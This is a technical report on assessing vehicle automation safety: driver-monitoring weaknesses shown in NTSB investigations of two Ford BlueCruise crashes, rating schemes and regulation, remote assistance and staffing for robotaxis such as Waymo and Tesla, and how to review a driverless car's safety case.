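People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. *Automation complacency* is the tendency to check a dependable machine less and to notice its failures late or not at all. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers at a simulated flight task tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. Volunteers with the constant system caught about a third of the faults it missed, while those with the varying system caught about four-fifths. When monitoring the gauges was their only job, volunteers caught faults very efficiently with either system. Complacency therefore required consistent automation and other work to do, and a driver on a clear freeway with a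 navigation screen has both.

Each uneventful trip also gives ordinary owners a reason to watch less closely. Suppose a system misses one serious hazard every 50,000 miles and its owner drives 12,000 miles a year. About four owners in five would finish the first year without seeing a miss. The San Antonio car had covered a similar distance, 11,970 miles.

Even a driver who is looking at the road may not act. In test-track experiments that Victor and colleagues published in 2018, 76 people supervised a highly reliable car, which then failed to respond to an object in its path. Twenty-one of them (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it, and neither reminders to watch the road nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented this. These drivers had expected the car to avoid the object. Drivers may trust the car more on a test track than in traffic, so the proportion may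 be different on public roads. But no camera-based DMS can confirm that a driver who is looking at a hazard intends to respond to it.

Studies of everyday driving summarised in the NTSB's report on the Ford crashes found that drivers using Level 2 systems handle phones and screens more than they do when driving manually, and look away for longer at a time. Part of the difference may be choice, since people are likely to switch the automation on when the road is easy or when they want a free hand. That explanation fits less well with a field trial in which drivers did considerably more unrelated activity with a later version of one carmaker's system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with an earlier one. The trial suggests that better automation led drivers to supervise it less well.

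In an IIHS survey, the share of owners comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers. Those who were more comfortable also reported doing more things other than driving. Reminders do not clearly stop this. In another study, drivers using systems that required hands on the wheel triggered the first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or roughly every three minutes at freeway speed.

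Hands-free operation probably makes drivers less attentive. Newsday (2026) quoted Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, who argued that people who are allowed to take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off the driving too. Some evidence from hands-on systems supports her argument. When a car lets the driver share the steering, it holds its lane less precisely, and the driver stays more engaged because they notice this. Remote staff who monitor driverless cars have a similar problem staying vigilant.

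### Whether Level 2 prevents crashes anyway

The available studies do not show that automation prevents more crashes than inattention causes. If it did, weaker supervision might be acceptable. In 2024 Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared the crash rates of vehicles with and without partial automation, including the Nissan Rogue, and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Some crashes were less common in the equipped cars, but this was also true on slower roads where drivers seldom use the feature, which suggests that other differences between the cars or their owners were responsible.

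Her results cover older systems, most of which required hands on the wheel, so they cannot rule out a benefit from newer ones. But no one has established such a benefit since. *Partial automation safeguards*, which sets out IIHS's current ratings, calls partial automation a convenience feature and states that there is no evidence it makes driving safer. Tesla claims a large safety gain for Full Self-Driving, but as Senator Markey's office has objected, the company compares its cars with a US fleet that is much older on average.

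Some false alarms have to be tolerated in automatic emergency braking (AEB) because it demonstrably prevents crashes. A convenience feature has no such demonstrated safety benefit, so a regulator can reasonably ask its maker to monitor drivers strictly enough to keep them watching the road, even if that irritates customers.

### San Antonio: the timer that kept resetting

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the Ford's centre screen. The DMS recorded where he looked during the last five seconds:

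| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver looked at the screen for four of the five seconds in which the car travelled nearly 550 feet. None of his looks at the road lasted more than 0.4 seconds, which the NTSB judged too short to recognise the stopped Honda as a hazard. But a 0.2-second glance at the windshield is enough to reset Ford's five-second timer, so the DMS issued no alert in those five seconds and rated him attentive with medium to high confidence. Each glance at the screen was also under the two-second maximum in NHTSA's voluntary guidelines for in-car devices.

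The car alerted the driver to look back at the road 29 seconds before impact and again 8 seconds before. It issued each alert only after he had looked away for at least five continuous seconds. In total, the NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. His eyes returned to the windshield after the second alert, but three seconds later he was reading the screen again. He afterwards told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. The DMS classification agreed with his account, so an investigator with only those two sources would have been misled.

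Euro NCAP's current protocol uses a timer that adds up short glances away from the road. The car must warn the driver once they have looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and only a look at the road of at least two seconds resets the count. If a driver repeatedly looks at a screen for 2.5 seconds and at the road for half a second, the warning is due after 11.5 seconds.

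| Time from start | Driver looks at | Ford's timer at the end | Cumulative count at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 s | Screen | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| 2.5 to 3.0 s | Road | 0 | 2.5 s |
| 3.0 to 5.5 s | Screen | 2.5 s | 5.0 s |
| 5.5 to 6.0 s | Road | 0 | 5.0 s |
| 6.0 to 8.5 s | Screen | 2.5 s | 7.5 s |
| 8.5 to 9.0 s | Road | 0 | 7.5 s |
| 9.0 to 11.5 s | Screen | 2.5 s | 10.0 s: alert |

Ford's timer never passes 2.5 seconds, so the driver could look away for 50 seconds of every minute for an hour and hear no alert. But the cumulative count triggers an alert after 11.5 seconds.

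Anyone assessing a DMS can use the same arithmetic to find the worst behaviour that a rule permits. Under Ford's rule, a driver can repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2, which leaves the road unwatched 96% of the time. Euro NCAP also requires an alert after any single look away of more than three seconds. A driver could avoid both of its limits by looking away three times for 2.9 seconds each, with 0.2-second glances in between, and then watching the road for two seconds. That still leaves the road unwatched 78% of the time. However, the cumulative rule forces a two-second look at the road about every 11 seconds, while Ford's rule never requires one.

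It is less certain whether Euro NCAP's limits would have saved the Honda's driver. The estimate of 14 to 20 seconds is well above the 10-second limit, but the surviving data do not show whether the Ford's driver looked at the road for two seconds during that time, which would have restarted the count. It is clearer that the three-second limit would have triggered the alert that came 8 seconds before impact at least two seconds earlier, when the Honda was already in clear view. The Ford's driver needed to brake about 1.8 seconds before impact, so he had time to react to either alert if it had held his attention.

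### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

The Philadelphia driver received an alert 26 seconds before impact, and her eyes were back on the road three seconds later. Throughout the last five seconds, the driver monitoring system recorded her gaze as on the windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence, yet she did not react to the two stopped cars ahead.

The same camera saved one still image, two seconds before the crash. It shows her upright and facing forward with both eyes open. Her left hand is at the top of the frame, holding a dark object with a straight lower edge and curved corners, her thumb wrapped around the side facing her. The steering wheel is just outside the picture, but investigators worked out from the positions of everything else that the object was at the top of the wheel and that her forearms were resting on the rim.

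In November 2024, NTSB investigators tested how the DMS would classify a driver's gaze at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. At a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, they parked another 2022 Mach-E, adjusted its seat and steering column to match the crash image, and connected a display that showed the system's gaze classification live. A volunteer held a phone six inches long and three inches wide at the top of the wheel. He looked in turn at the phone and at each of the markers that investigators had put on the windshield and on the dashboard just below it.

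| What the volunteer looked at | How the DMS classified it |
|---|---|
| Phone held upright | Windshield |
| Phone held sideways | Windshield |
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Markers on the windshield | Windshield |
| Markers just below the windshield | Instruments, with one mixed result |

The result was mixed only when the phone was sideways and the driver had to move his head to see past it. Otherwise the system told the windshield from the dashboard correctly, even with markers about three inches from the boundary, so the problem was not poor precision. The camera measures the direction of the eyes, and a phone propped on the wheel lies in nearly the same direction as the road behind it. The camera also cannot see anything between the top of the wheel and the windshield, because it sits on the steering column. Fixing this would require the car to recognise the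 phone itself, or how the driver's hands were holding it, rather than track the eyes more accurately.

The test used one person in a parked car, and he was three inches taller than the Philadelphia driver. It shows that the system would have let her use a phone without an alert, but it doesn't establish that she was using one. The NTSB considers phone use likely and lists it alongside her impairment, her speed and her overreliance on the automation. Any of these could explain why she failed to respond. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and in March 2026 the case had no trial date.

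IIHS had already found this weakness in its first ratings of partial automation. Its engineers held a foam block the size of a phone in both hands and recorded whether each hands-free system detected it. Ford's system did not, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), published nine days after the Philadelphia crash.

### What raters and regulators demand

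No US rule sets a minimum standard for driver monitoring. Existing schemes differ in how soon the system must alert the driver and which methods of fooling it they test for.

| Scheme | First alert | Other main conditions | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS safeguard rating | Visual and audible within 10 seconds | Third type of alert or slowdown by 20 seconds; slowdown by 35 seconds; call for help; lockout | Voluntary rating |
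| Euro NCAP, October 2025 protocol | After 3 seconds of looking away | 10 seconds in any 30 seconds; 2-second look to reset; phone detection | Voluntary, but needed for a top rating |
| UN Regulation 171 | After 5 seconds of looking away | Escalating warnings; safe stop if the driver does not respond; lockout after repeated disengagement | Binding on approvals in countries that apply it |
| US federal standard | None | None | None |

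UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, the UN's term for what are broadly Level 2 systems. It took effect in September 2024 under the 1958 agreement, which the United States has not joined, so it does not apply to cars sold there. Its five-second limit on looking away from the road matches the one Ford chose for the Mach-E, so a car can meet the regulation's basic timing requirement and still let the driver look away from a freeway for five seconds.

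The European Union's requirement is broader because it also applies during manual driving. A camera-based distraction warning has been mandatory in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. Carmakers that sell in both the EU and the United States therefore already have the hardware and software to monitor a driver's gaze, which weakens any argument that an American standard would come too early.

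Of the first 14 systems IIHS rated, one was acceptable overall (Toyota's Teammate on the Lexus LS), two were marginal and 11 were poor. Ford's BlueCruise was poor overall, largely because of other features, such as letting the driver switch off AEB. It scored "acceptable" for driver monitoring and "good", the top mark, for attention reminders, the function that failed in San Antonio. In the reminders test, an engineer looks away from the road and doesn't look back, which Ford's system handles well. The test doesn't cover a driver who keeps glancing back.

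A system's separate scores can differ widely. General Motors' Super Cruise was the only system to meet all of IIHS's emergency requirements, including the lockout, yet it scored poor for monitoring. Lexus Teammate began visual and audible alerts four seconds after the test driver looked away and started slowing the car after 16 seconds. Three systems, from Genesis and Lexus, took no emergency action no matter how long the driver ignored them.

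Euro NCAP's protocol comes closest to covering the failures in the two Ford crashes. It directly addresses the accumulated glances in the San Antonio crash. The NTSB describes phone test positions at 9 to 11 o'clock and 1 to 3 o'clock on the wheel, but the Philadelphia driver seems to have held her phone at the very top. An assessor should therefore also ask for results with the phone at the top, since a pass elsewhere on the wheel does not guarantee one there.

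These schemes test whether the car detects inattention and how quickly it warns the driver. None measures whether the driver then avoids a crash, which is harder to test repeatably. Victor's experiments suggest that drivers who are looking at the road still fail to act often enough that this needs a separate test, in which drivers who have spent half an hour with a reliable system meet a hazard that it does not respond to.

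### The recommendations and the replies

The NTSB had asked for an American standard before. In 2020, after a Tesla driver who was playing a phone game died in Mountain View, California, it recommended that NHTSA and SAE International develop performance standards for driver monitoring together, and that NHTSA then require them on Level 2 cars. SAE never replied. NHTSA told NTSB investigators in July 2025 that SAE had shown little interest and that it could write standards by itself, and in November 2025 it presented early results from its research. The NTSB closed the old recommendations and issued new ones, which the NTSB (2026) sent by letter on 14 April:

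- H-26-1 asks the US Department of Transportation for comprehensive guidelines on Level 2 systems. These should cover the use of AEB, speed assistance and driver monitoring together, designs that keep drivers engaged, complacency and misuse, and maximum speeds that match what a system can do.
- H-26-4 asks NHTSA to require a DMS on every new Level 2 car. The DMS must warn about accumulated short glances, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it, and time its alerts to keep eyes-off-road periods short.
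- H-26-5 asks Ford to make the same three changes in its new vehicles.
- H-26-6 asks Ford to keep AEB on during BlueCruise in new vehicles and to limit how far above the speed limit the cruise control may go. The Mach-E allowed up to 20 mph.

The letters requested answers within 90 days, a period that ended in mid-July. No formal reply from NHTSA or Ford appears to be public, but Ford responded through the press when the Board announced its findings. Noble's *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* quoted a spokesperson who said the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, called alcohol a key factor and promised to take the recommendations seriously.

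That answer is accurate but incomplete. The DMS worked as Ford designed it, and the NTSB criticizes the design. Alcohol was a factor in both crashes, but in San Antonio the drunk driver was the man in the stopped Honda. Police found no sign of intoxication in the Ford's driver, so alcohol does not explain the San Antonio glances. Ford has a better answer to part of H-26-6. It says that from version 1.4 onwards, drivers cannot use BlueCruise with AEB switched off, but both crashed cars ran version 1.0.

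The two recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles, so a Mach-E already on the road would keep its 0.2-second reset, even though a software change might be enough to alter it. A recall could reach those cars. NHTSA opened an investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024. According to CBT News' *NHTSA opens initial investigation into Ford BlueCruise*, the agency set out to determine whether the system keeps drivers attentive. NHTSA raised the investigation to an engineering analysis in January 2025. By then, it had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 non-crash reports involving the investigated Fords and similar models. It is unclear from these totals how many involved inattention, and they are probably incomplete because carmakers have gaps in their information about crashes.

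### Tesla's recall and the Fairfield crash

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after cars using it struck parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. A software update made alerts more prominent, added checks when the driver switches the steering on, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. IIHS rated both of Tesla's systems poor, but it tested software from before the recall, so the ratings do not measure the update's effect.

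NHTSA closed the original investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. Updated cars had continued to crash, and part of the remedy was opt-in and could be reversed by owners. The query was still open in late 2025. Drivers who want to look at a phone have a reason to turn off an optional safeguard, and they are the drivers who most need it.

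Similar crashes have continued, although their causes are often unclear. In June 2024, a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fullerton, California, where an officer was working at the scene of a fatal crash. The officer got out of the way in time. The driver told police he had been using the car's "self-drive" mode and was on his phone, according to ABC News' *Tesla driver tells police he was using 'self-drive' system*. Police did not confirm which system, if any, was on.

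A more serious crash followed just before midnight on 13 October 2026 near Fairfield, California. Highway patrol officers had closed four lanes of Interstate 80 with cones and flares after an earlier fatal collision. A Tesla drove into the closure at freeway speed and hit a patrol car with two officers inside, seriously injuring both. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep and that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*.

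His statement is the main evidence for both claims. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was on, and that police had released neither the car's model nor its software version. Infobae's *Un Tesla chocó contra una patrulla en California mientras su conductor dormía* (2026) reports that, a week after the crash, police had also not said whether the car had issued alerts or whether the driver had responded to any.

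If he was asleep with the system on, the most important fact is how long he had been asleep. IIHS allows a car up to 35 seconds after the driver stops paying attention before it must begin to slow, and a car at 70 mph covers about two-thirds of a mile in that time. A driver who dozed off 10 seconds before the cones could have crashed in a car that met every IIHS deadline. Several minutes of sleep would mean that the camera had failed to recognise closed eyes, or that the alerts had failed to wake him and the car had not stopped. The car's logs should show when the system was engaged, how it classified the driver and when it issued each alert. Neither the highway patrol nor Tesla appears to have published them, so the crash cannot yet count as evidence for or against the monitoring in Tesla's current software.

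## Judging remote human support for vehicles with no driver

A robotaxi has no driver to monitor, but remote workers help it when it encounters a situation it cannot resolve. Like the driver of a Level 2 car, they can misjudge a scene or respond too late. An assessor needs to know what these workers can make the car do and how many are free when cars need help.

### Advice or control

SAE's J3016 distinguishes two kinds of remote work. In *remote assistance*, a worker gives the vehicle information or advice, and the ADS keeps driving. In *remote driving*, the worker steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle over a network.

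Delay matters far more in remote driving than in remote advice. If video takes 150 milliseconds to reach the worker and a command takes as long to return, the car travels more than 4 feet in that time at 10 mph and about 20 feet at 45 mph, before counting the worker's reaction time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on the industry from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. An adviser can take several seconds to answer if the car is waiting somewhere safe, but in the middle of a junction that delay holds up other traffic.

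### One question about a school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was loading children on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required the car to stop. It did, and was the first vehicle to do so, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash while the stop arms were still out.

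Errors can enter such an exchange at every step:

| Step | In Austin | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops and sends a question | It asked about the bus's signals | The software is confident but wrong, so the car never asks |
| The network carries the question and pictures | To Michigan | Delay, poor video or a lost connection |
| A worker takes the request | Another car passed the bus before the reply | No worker is free |
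| The worker answers | "No" | The worker misreads the scene or the question |
| The car checks the answer and acts | It drove on | The car cannot tell that the answer is false |

The last step deserves the most attention because all seven American operators that Markey questioned said their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. Waymo's cars are supposed to refuse an unsafe path, and the company has published a video in which one delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Sensors can detect a cyclist, so the car has its own evidence against the advice. In Austin, the worker gave the car false information about what some lights meant. The road ahead was probably clear, so a collision check would have had no reason to reject the advice. This explanation is an inference, as the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

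Markey's office raised two other possible explanations, delayed video and a worker without a US driving licence. Neither fits well. The worker was in Michigan, and the car had already stopped for the stop arms, so a picture one second old would still have shown them. Poor video or a careless answer remains possible. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, but the Waymo had stopped correctly until the worker gave it the wrong answer. For questions to remote workers about school buses, police officers or railway crossings, an assessor should ask whether the car stays stopped when its own sensors contradict the worker's answer. NHTSA is separately investigating whether Waymo's recall fixed its wider school bus problem, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported in November.

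Remote workers can also do things that a car cannot. The NTSB found that after a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

### What the operators have disclosed

Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to the seven companies on 3 February 2026. Their replies and follow-up messages are the best public account of who does this work.

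| Company | Can a worker drive the vehicle? | Where the workers are | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, with one exception at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | No | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
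| Motional | No | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Aurora (trucks) | No | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |

Aurora (2026) told the senator that the delay should not affect safety, because a truck that gets no reply pulls off the road by itself. This is the right design when the remote human only advises the truck, and an assessor can test it by cutting the connection.

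Waymo said in its 17 February reply that its workers do not watch the cars continuously. A car sends a request, an available worker certified for that type responds, and the car uses or rejects the advice. The car often resolves the question before the worker answers. The exception in the table is a tool for a car that has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained worker in the United States can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. At the time of the reply, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

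The company also said it retrains its workers every six months and withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake. In 2025 the testing firm TÜV SÜD audited the programme against an industry best practice and examined whether the workers were assisting the vehicles rather than driving them.

Markey's office objects that about half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. The extra tenth of a second of communication delay matters little to a car that is waiting for advice. The licence is a better objection, since many requests depend on road rules, which differ between countries. Waymo replies that it teaches these workers local road rules and reserves complex emergencies for staff in the United States. A worker in Michigan made the one error that investigators have documented in detail, so location alone is a poor guide to competence.

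No company would say how often its workers intervene. Waymo called the raw number immaterial because its cars settle most requests on their own. That is a fair point about the raw number, but it does not justify withholding how often and how long cars have to wait for a person. A city needs those two figures to predict when cars will block its streets.

### Crashes with a remote driver in control

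Tesla stated in its letter of 26 March that its workers may take direct control as a last resort, when the car is moving at no more than 2 mph. The car then prevents them from driving it faster than 10 mph. Tesla argues that this clears a badly placed car sooner than sending someone to fetch it.

In May 2026, Tesla stopped redacting the crash descriptions it files with NHTSA, which made the details public. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counted 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, and a remote worker was driving in five of them.

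| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the first two crashes happened with a safety monitor but no passengers in the car. The last three caused only property damage.

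Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) observed that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision. This is true by definition, because successful interventions do not produce crash reports. Calculating a crash rate would require the number of takeovers, which Tesla does not publish. Remote operators also take over in awkward places. In Dallas, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, the car was between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV, where a driver in the seat might also have scraped something.

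Still, all five cars hit stationary objects at low speed, which suggests that the workers had trouble judging a car's position from video. The first two crashes happened close to the 10 mph limit. The later three happened at 2 mph or less, but that is too few crashes to show that Tesla has become more careful.

The coded fields in the federal data can be misleading. Tesla reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, and in two it did not mark a remote operator in the driver field, so the operator appears only in the written description. An assessor should separate these crashes, in which a remote operator was driving, from those in which the ADS was driving.

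Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021. This supports the companies' statements that remote workers only advise. It is weak evidence of how good the advice is, because a wrong answer such as the one in Austin produces no crash report unless the car hits something.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in these requests created a backlog, which led to cars adding to the congestion.

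Waymo at first would not give totals. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a company representative told the California Public Utilities Commission in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Waymo later reported 1,593 stoppages to the commission, each lasting at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so each car stopped about twice on average, although some accounts describe the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

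The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the county transportation authority (SFCTA) and other agencies at a hearing on 2 March that the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline. SFCTA reported that at least three cars directly hindered emergency crews. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Crews had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand.

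Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". The record mostly supports him. Waymo did not suspend service immediately because it wanted passengers to finish their trips, and the utility's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic. But the software contributed, because Waymo had designed the confirmation check for a much smaller fleet. A weak phone signal may have contributed too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted cellular networks, but Waymo's account does not mention them.

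Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had improved staffing for major incidents, given its hotline dispatchers more training and begun sorting problems by urgency. But KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company would not say how many workers it had added. Without that number, the city cannot tell whether Waymo could handle another surge.

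The software change also has a drawback, because a car that requests help less often makes more decisions without human review. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the software makes these decisions well, but they probably include crossings that a worker had approved, so an assessor should ask for the results of the unassisted ones.

### How many workers are enough

The minimum number of workers depends on three quantities:

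workers kept busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle-hour × handling time in hours

Take an invented fleet of 3,000 cars. Each car sends one request an hour, and a worker needs one minute to deal with it. This keeps 3,000 × 1 × 1/60 = 50 workers busy. But requests arrive at random, so exactly 50 workers would fall further and further behind. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives the chance *C* that a new request finds all *N* workers busy. If *a* is the number kept busy and *h* the handling time, the average wait is

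C × h / (N − a)

| Workers on duty | Chance that a car has to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 84% | 50 seconds |
| 55 | 38% | 5 seconds |
| 60 | 12% | Less than 1 second |
| 70 | 0.5% | Almost none |

With 70 workers the service looks generously staffed, but that would be too few if the power failed in one city and 800 of the cars each reached a dark traffic light after every five minutes of driving and asked for confirmation every time. Answering those cars without delay would take 160 workers, and the other 2,200 cars would still need about 37, for a total of about 197.

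If 37 of the 70 workers serve the other cities, the remaining 33 can answer 33 requests a minute. Each of the 800 cars therefore gets an answer about once every 24 minutes. In that time, it drives for five minutes, waits at a junction for 18 and then waits one more while a worker deals with its request.

Reducing the number of help requests does more than hiring. If the cars requested help at only one dark traffic light in ten, the company would need 16 workers instead of 160, and the original 70 would be enough. But engineers can only eliminate requests they have foreseen, and an earthquake or a flood may cause others. A company therefore also needs reserve staff it can call in quickly, and a rule for when to stop taking passengers and take its cars off the roads.

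The example resembles Waymo only in scale. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 workers on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 in February, or one for every 43 cars. If the number of workers were still 70, the November fleet of 4,488 would have one for every 64. Having fewer workers per car could be safe if the cars request help less often, as Waymo expects, but confirming this would require figures for requests and handling times.

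### What to ask, and which rules apply

Most of the questions that an assessor should put to an operator have no binding answer in the United States:

| Question | Evidence to request | Rule or standard |
|---|---|---|
| What can a worker make the car do? | Every available command, its speed limit and whether the car can refuse it | J3016 defines the roles; a voluntary 2023 industry best practice bars advisers from driving |
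| How many workers are there per car? | Staffing, requests and waits in the busiest hour, and a surge plan | No US minimum |
| How does the company train them? | Test results and error rates for each type of request | California's section 227.38(f), with voluntary industry guidance |
| Where do they work? | Sites, licences and a backup if one site fails | No federal standard |
| How much delay is acceptable? | The worst delay measured, and the point at which the car stops accepting input | No federal standard |
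| What does the company record? | The question, the pictures shown, the answer and the car's action, all with times | Federal crash reports include a field for a remote operator, but only for crashes |
| Who answers the emergency services? | Hold times during past surges | California's AB 1777 |

AB 1777, the most concrete of these, has required operators since 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The San Francisco dispatcher waited more than 50 minutes. An assessor should check that the people who answer this line are not also handling the cars' requests.

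Other jurisdictions have gone further on some points. The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles allow a remote operator to intervene but not to drive, so the ADS must keep performing the driving task. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires licensed operators to detect and respond to problems during journeys with nobody in charge, but the full scheme is not yet in force. The UN working group that drafted the first global ADS rules listed remote assistance among the matters those rules did not address.

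China's regulators long required roughly one remote worker for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, a website that argues for the benefits of technology, though they have since relaxed the rule. At that ratio, the invented fleet would have 1,000 workers, far more than the 197 it needed in the power cut. But most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day and could become complacent, as Level 2 drivers can.

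U.S. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote workers, for network delay and for reporting. The announcement does not mention staffing levels. The cars in San Francisco stood still for minutes because too few people were free to answer them, and a limit on network delay would shorten each exchange by only fractions of a second.

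## Reviewing a safety case and the engineering standards behind it

A *safety case* is a single argument, backed by evidence, that a driverless car is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. It brings together evidence such as brake tests and staffing figures, each of which covers one part of the car's safety. The company that developed the vehicle usually writes the safety case.

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car slows to 20 mph beside a parked van". Evidence may be a test report, a driving log or an analysis. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to accept the claim. The argument needs the closest reading, because a genuine test report may support only a narrower claim than the one it is cited for.

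Engineers commonly draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which splits a broad claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence. The tree makes a missing branch easy to spot. But as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out, the notation offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough.

### A pedestrian behind a parked van

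Suppose a company claims that its robotaxi "safely handles a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van" on streets with a 25 mph limit. The table shows an invented safety case for this claim and the weak points a reviewer should question.

| Part of the case | What the company wrote | Where to push |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits a pedestrian who has entered its lane | The company left out swerving into a cyclist |
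| Triggering condition: the circumstances that set off the danger | A van hides an adult, who steps out 30 feet ahead | Children are harder to see, and some people step out closer |
| Acceptance criterion | No contact in at least 99% of such encounters | Who chose 99%, and how hard may the car hit the other 1%? |
| Test evidence | 40 track runs at 20 mph with a dummy, none with contact; 20,000 simulated runs | The limit is 25 mph, and 40 runs are few |
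| Residual risk | "Rare" encounters at less than 30 feet | The company should replace "rare" with a number |

A reviewer can check the speed with simple arithmetic, assuming the car begins to brake 0.3 seconds after the pedestrian appears and then slows at 0.7 g, which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Approach speed | Distance needed to stop | Result with the pedestrian 30 feet ahead |
|---|---|---|
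| 25 mph | 41 feet | Hits the pedestrian at 15 mph |
| 20 mph | 28 feet | Stops 2 feet short |
| 15 mph | 17 feet | Stops 13 feet short |

The sensors and brakes are the same in every row, so the outcome depends on how fast the car was going before anyone was visible. The case therefore also needs a claim that the car slows to 20 mph or less beside vans that block its sensors' view. Logs from city driving could support this claim, but a track test that starts at 20 mph cannot.

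The 40 clean runs are also weaker evidence than they look. A car that failed in 7% of these encounters would have about a 5% chance of passing all 40. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 clean runs, so the company's claim depends on its simulator.

Some companies would prefer to compare the car with a human driver. At 25 mph, a driver who takes 1.15 seconds to start braking covers 42 feet in that time and hits the pedestrian at full speed, so the robotaxi that hits at 15 mph does better. But a careful driver might have slowed on seeing the van. Waymo made this kind of comparison after the Santa Monica crash, in which a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that its model of an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the model driver approaches at the same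 speed as the car, the comparison tests reactions but not whether 17 mph was too fast.

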